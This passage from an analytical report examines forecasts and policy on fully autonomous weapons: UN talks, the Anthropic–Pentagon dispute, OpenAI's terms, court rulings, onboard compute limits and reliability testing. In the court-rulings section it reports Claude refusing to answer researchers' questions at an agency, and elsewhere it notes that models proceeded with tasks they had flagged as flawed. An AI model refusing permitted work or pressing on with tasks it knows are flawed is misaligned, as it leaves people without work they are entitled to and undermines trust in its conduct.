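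The opponents' conduct varied. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberately stalling but described the Americans as seeking a statement everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) says the blocking states objected mainly to the agreement being binding, whatever limits it might contain.

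Some delegates argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Trumbull, who was not speaking for any government, makes arguments that could support them. The law has never required commanders to be certain, only to make reasonable judgements in good faith on the information they have. Whether a weapon's use is lawful also depends on the weapon, the operator and the place. A treaty that limited every autonomous weapon to six hours of operation, for instance, would be needlessly strict in the deep ocean and could be far too lenient in a town.

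That is a good argument against one fixed number for all weapons, but a weaker one against a binding duty to set and record limits for each mission, which would let commanders choose the numbers. The Red Cross agrees that existing law already restricts these weapons, but wants states to spell out what the law requires so that developers and users know what is allowed. More than 100 states went further at the conference and called for new law, arguing that such weapons raise fundamentally new problems. Even if the experts agree on a text by 2028, a single party to the convention can still block it.

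## Judging forecasts of when fully autonomous weapons will arrive

The experts who must draft an instrument by 2028 will be writing rules for fully autonomous weapons, which some forecasters expect within a few years and others think may never arrive. The forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events.

| Event | What has to happen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
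| First use | A weapon chooses a target and attacks it while nobody can step in | It has happened, though the date depends on the definition |
| Routine use within tight limits | Armies do this regularly, on short missions, against few kinds of target, with few civilians nearby | Established for weapons that hunt radars, but apparently still at the test stage for small drones |
| Warranted trust in long missions among civilians | Evidence shows that a weapon can work alone for weeks in a populated area and very rarely attack wrongly | No publicly known weapon has such evidence |

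An army can bring about the first use of a fully autonomous weapon just by ordering it, even if the weapon is bad, but trusting the weapon is justified only if it has a record of trials. An army could send a drone to patrol a town unsupervised for a month before that record existed, and the mission would not be justified.

Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that by 2027 armies would have weapons that chose their own targets, and could therefore leave them on patrol in towns. Armies now have such weapons, but it does not follow that they can leave them on patrol. We learn almost nothing from a drone that explodes at a petrol station nine minutes after crossing the front about how a weapon would perform over a town for a month.

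Even the first use of fully autonomous weapons has no agreed date, so a forecaster who doesn't define them can pick whichever of several dates suits the forecast. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx since the early 1980s. Schraagen mentions a disputed claim that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked on their own in Libya in 2020, and cites a 2023 New Scientist report of the first confirmed use of a "killer robot", in Ukraine. In June 2026, New Scientist reported the first killing of soldiers by fully autonomous drones.

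### Scoring past forecasts

The best-known forecast is in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people have signed. It said that deploying weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention would be "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". Its example was an armed quadcopter that finds and kills people who meet set criteria. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people make all their targeting decisions.

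This was a forecast about feasibility, and it has been fairly accurate. If the Ukrainian developer's account of the Chasiv Yar test is true, drones that hunted people appeared about nine years after the letter. The strike in Zaporizhzhia came after eleven years, although people chose the petrol station. Eleven years only loosely fits "years, not decades", but the letter's forecast was much closer than any that expected nothing before 2040.

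The letter also predicted that if a major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would be virtually inevitable and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for warlords and terrorists to buy. Drones are now cheap and widespread in Ukraine, but those that choose their own targets seem to be a small minority, so the prediction about autonomous weapons has not come true yet. The letter did not predict when the weapons could be trusted, since its signatories wanted to ban offensive ones beyond meaningful human control.

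In 2017 ZDNet's *UK bans fully autonomous weapons after Elon Musk letter* described autonomous weapons as "on the cusp of becoming a reality", partly because the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov had announced drones that would find targets and make decisions by themselves. A manufacturer's announcement was weak evidence that such weapons were about to arrive. Schraagen quotes a warning that modern simulation and prototyping tools make it easy to demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are idealised enough.

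Officials at the time mostly predicted what people would allow. Ash Carter, US defense secretary from 2015 to 2017, was "certain our public will insist on a human being involved" when force is used, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His deputy, Robert Work, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber and electronic warfare. The Pentagon still says that a human makes its critical decisions, so these statements have not been proved wrong. But they were forecasts about policy, which a later government can change quickly.

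Newer official dates are targets for organisations to meet, not predictions of how often autonomous weapons will attack wrongly. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a pathway to an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The Army's guidance calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles and reconnaissance by fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028. The Army could meet that target by fielding the systems within tight limits.

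### Driverless cars and the word "never"

In a 2024 chapter, Schraagen takes the opposite view from the open letter. He says that believers in autonomous technology always see it "just around the corner", and argues that the technology in the film *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of small drones recognise faces and kill large numbers of people, may never materialise. As evidence, he lists failed predictions about driverless cars.

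| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015: "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Driverless taxis came later, and only in limited areas |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: private car ownership in US cities will "all but end" by 2025 | It did not happen |
| General Motors, 2017: mass production of fully autonomous vehicles in 2019 | It did not happen, and its subsidiary Cruise later lost its California driverless permits |

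He adds that Uber, Lyft, Volkswagen and Ford had abandoned their own efforts by the end of 2022, after the industry had invested more than $100 billion since 2010.

The central idea behind the listed predictions has since partly come true, though late. By June 2026, two years after the list, Waymo's taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The taxis are in routine use, but only in mapped areas, under weather rules and with remote staff, and no company runs a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can.

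The list was also a poor guide to the odds. Schraagen chose predictions that had failed, so the list could not show what share of all predictions fail. And a company's decision to give up reflects the company as much as the technology. Someone who had concluded in 2022 that driverless taxis would never work would have been proved wrong within a few years.

His claim that the technology "may never materialise" also can't be refuted, since the technology can always turn up later. He criticises his opponents for a similar problem, complaining that they treat "the foreseeable future" as a horizon that recedes whenever the technology fails to appear. To be testable, his claim needs a date and a description of the weapon. The evidence from July 2026 already counts heavily against it if he means a drone that picks an object to hit without a human decision, but it still stands if he means swarms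 that reliably recognise individual faces, or a month-long patrol that can tell refugees from soldiers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, this question of timing became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over a $200 million contract. Anthropic's Claude models were in use on classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, of which only the second is about reliability.

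In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power them today. Separately, he said that overseeing the weapons requires guardrails "which don't exist today". He also said that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

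Amodei's forecast is "not yet", with no date. He also doesn't say what failure rate, operating conditions or test results would change his answer, so an outsider cannot tell how far he thinks the models are from being ready. His claim is plausible, given how often recent models went ahead with tasks they had identified as flawed, but his statement includes no measurements.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, answered with two examples. In the first, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said that a human operator might be unable to identify the missile by eye, and that an automatic counterattack in space would carry little risk. Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic Deal Culture Clash* adds that AI might have to tell the missile from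 a decoy and choose which weapon to use. His second example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping.

These are good examples of routine use within tight limits. The missions are short, the targets are objects, and few or no civilians are nearby. They resemble the job of the ship's gun and do not address Amodei's point about weapons that need the judgement of trained troops. Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, and that he turned down this approach because he could not predict every use the military would find over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Michael also said that the Pentagon was developing procedures that would allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk, which is close to what supporters of bounded autonomy recommend.

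The two men also meant different things by "reliable". Amodei was talking about whether a model makes mistakes. Michael said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle", meaning a supplier that keeps providing the product.

Horowitz thinks the quarrel was needless. He agrees with Anthropic that large language models are not ready for autonomous weapons, but says the Pentagon was not trying to use them that way. The weapon he describes as feasible now is a loitering munition with an image classifier trained on something very specific, such as Russian tanks. Amodei's claim does not cover that software. A tank classifier could be good enough for two hours over an empty battlefield even if Claude were unfit for any weapon, and improving Claude would not make the classifier safer.

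### OpenAI's terms and the court rulings

On 27 February Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. According to Transformer, OpenAI's terms forbid the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The company says it will enforce this by keeping its models in data centres and off "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone.

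However, OpenAI had also accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Its terms require human control only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy does. The Directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so the terms may rule out few such weapons. Transformer also cites a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's monitoring software could not confirm whether a person had reviewed an attack.

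Keeping a model in a data centre does not rule out every autonomous weapon, because a drone could send its pictures to the model and attack whatever the model selected, with nobody watching. Horowitz argues that a system that depends on the cloud almost by definition cannot power an autonomous weapon, because such a weapon generally has no data link. But a weapon with a data link can still operate without human supervision. Transformer cites a report by Ross Anderson in The Atlantic that Anthropic rejects OpenAI's premise. Anderson called the distinction between models in the cloud and models on weapons "less a wall and more of a gradient", since networks can now link drones on the battlefield to data centres. OpenAI's rule does keep its models out of the month-long patrol in this report's example, because that patrol has no data link.

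Anthropic and OpenAI both sell this technology, so neither is a neutral judge of it. Anthropic has an interest in seeming careful and in avoiding blame for a wrongful attack, and OpenAI gained business that Anthropic was losing. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars, which makes its position harder to dismiss as marketing but doesn't show that its technical claim is true.

The courts have divided over the designation. In August a federal judge in California struck down one version as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, since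 it had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such refusals. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant it.

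None of these rulings decides whether frontier models are reliable enough for weapons. But the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's argument that a model which might refuse during an operation is a security risk. This creates a difficulty for developers, because a weapon that works alone must hold fire when it is unsure. A commander whose weapon has just failed to fire may not be able to tell whether it refused because of the supplier's terms or because conditions had changed, and developers will feel pressure to reduce both kinds of refusal.

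### Pressure to field weapons before they have earned trust

IBTimes UK's *Britain's military will ensure drones are always under human control* reports that in 2017 the British armed forces minister, Mark Lancaster, promised that British weapons would "always be under human control". But at about the same time General Sir Richard Barrons, a former senior commander, said that lethal autonomy was "bound to come", because other countries did not have the same scruples.

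In February 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules, saying they were outdated, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one.

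Britain has not adopted that change. After the Geneva conference another minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement appropriate to the context, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. That wording is broad enough that a government could decide that choosing an area before launch is appropriate involvement in some contexts.

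Carns's argument is about what enemies will do, and it would be just as strong if the weapons were much less reliable. Pressure from enemies therefore helps predict when armies will first use the weapons, but not when trust in them will be warranted. If rivalry grows, the gap between first use and warranted trust may widen, because armies will field weapons sooner while the evidence needed to justify trust will take as long to gather as before.

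The same pressure is visible in Washington. When Hegseth announced the new command, he complained that the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. KJZZ reports that in the audit of ten military AI projects described earlier, four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some officers are more careful. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a senior American special operations officer who wants AI to deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

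Horowitz is less worried, because he thinks militaries have strong reasons to avoid unreliable weapons. Soldiers' lives depend on their weapons, and the commander who activates one remains accountable. This argument is convincing for weapons that jam, miss or hit their own side, but less so for a drone that attacks the wrong truck, since the army that sent it may suffer no loss. Horowitz worries more about senior leaders who trust AI recommendations too much.

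Routine use could also spread gradually until it resembles the long mission. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that autonomy is old and that the urgent issue is the use of modern AI in a wider range of settings than earlier, more bounded systems. An army might extend a weapon's six-hour limit to twelve hours after a good month, then to two days, and add trucks to the target list. Each change would look small, so the weapon could end up spending weeks among civilians without anyone having to decide that it was fit to do so.

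### What data-centre models can do for a drone

AI has improved very fast, including at coping with unfamiliar situations, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows. If weapons improved at the same rate, the sceptics' "not soon" might hold true for only a few years. But the models with those scores run in data centres, and a drone without a communications link can use only its onboard computer.

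Memory is one limit. A frontier model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, would take up 500 gigabytes if engineers compressed each parameter to 4 bits. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) identifies the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone as an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which has at most 64 gigabytes of memory. A model with 8 billion parameters would fit easily, at about 4 gigabytes with the same compression, but it would store much less knowledge and be much worse at reasoning.

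Developers keep getting more ability out of smaller models, so this limit will loosen. If the memory needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as today's hypothetical 500-gigabyte one would fit into 64 gigabytes after three years and 4 gigabytes after seven. The halving time is invented, but the example shows that limits on onboard computing can delay an ability by years without preventing it.

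Power matters more on long missions. A small computer that draws 15 watts uses 10.8 kilowatt-hours in 30 days. At about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries for the computer alone would weigh 43 kilograms. Transformer lists short battery life among the main limits of today's drones. A large aircraft with an engine could easily spare 15 watts, and an uncrewed ship could run a whole server, so power mainly limits the small, cheap drones that armies want in large numbers.

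A drone could save power by running a larger model only when a small program detected something odd. That would help in cases like the flooded road, where the software detected a problem but responded badly. But if the small program failed to detect that the trucks on the road now carried refugees, the larger model would never run.

Before launch, data-centre models can still label footage, build simulated villages, search for situations in which the drone fails, and train a smaller model to imitate their answers. This last method, called distillation, gives the smaller model some of the larger one's ability, but the larger model's test results don't apply to the smaller one, which may fail on inputs that the larger one handles well. Better data may also help Britain. An August 2026 agreement allows it to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks'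 *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), which also calls for mandatory testing.

### How long testing takes, however good the model

Better software makes a weapon more likely to pass a reliability test but hardly shortens the test. By the rule of three, showing 99 percent reliability over a month takes about 300 month-long missions without a wrongful attack. A drone that fails in 1 month out of 1,000 would pass that test 74 percent of the time, and one that fails in 1 month out of 10,000 would pass 97 percent of the time, but both need the same 300 missions.

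The calendar time depends on the standard and on the number of drones flying at once.

| Chance of a month without a wrongful attack | Missions needed | Time with 100 drones | Time with 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 25 years | 2.5 years |

The table assumes that missions are independent, but a thousand drones over one province in the same month all meet the same weather, the same front and the same ceasefire, if there is one. As a test of how drones handle changes in those conditions, the month is closer to one trial than to a thousand. A rich country could reach the numbers in the right-hand column by buying more drones, but it would still need more months in more places, and an army has few chances to see how drones behave in a real ceasefire.

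New versions make this worse. If the developers replace the model every four months, as companies now do with their large models, the version being tested will be seven versions out of date by the end of a two-and-a-half-year test. An army can keep the version it is testing, but it then gives up the progress that was supposed to shorten the timetable.

Defenders can object that nobody tests a lieutenant on 300 month-long missions before giving her a bridge to hold. Her commander relies on long experience of how trained people behave. A general AI model might build up a comparable record, since millions of people may use it for many kinds of tasks, and good judgement in those tasks should count for something. A reasonable army could then demand fewer trials. How many fewer depends on whether good judgement in office work carries over to operating a drone above a town when its communications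 are jammed, and the mixed results on transfer to new settings are a reason for caution.

Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most barriers to military AI by bringing more research, quicker reviews and wider willingness to use it, but some would remain. The United States, for example, would still lack replacements for Chinese drone parts. Quicker reviews would lead to earlier first use and routine use, but they would also leave an army with less evidence about long missions, unless it kept good records while it fought.

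### Forecasts that could be checked

A useful forecast would name the event, the conditions, the evidence and the date. Opinion polls cannot provide such a forecast because they measure what people want armies to do. A survey about when AI will match human workers would not cover weapons testing. The following questions are specific enough for a forecaster to assign probabilities that can later be scored.

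| Event | Question |
|---|---|
| First use | Before 2028, will a UN investigation confirm an attack on people in which software chose the target and nobody could intervene? |
| Routine use within tight limits | Before 2030, will a government acknowledge using such weapons on at least 100 days in one year? |
| Warranted trust in long missions among civilians | Before 2035, will an independent body publish 3,000 month-long trials in varied, realistic conditions with no wrongful attack? |

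An unexpected development could settle either of the first two questions at short notice, but settling the last one requires trials that would be under way years beforehand. With 100 drones, the trials would take two and a half years, so they would have to begin by mid-2032 to finish by 2035, and earlier if the first version failed. Anyone who expects such trust by 2035 should therefore expect to see large, long and independent trials start well before then, provided that armies let outsiders see them.
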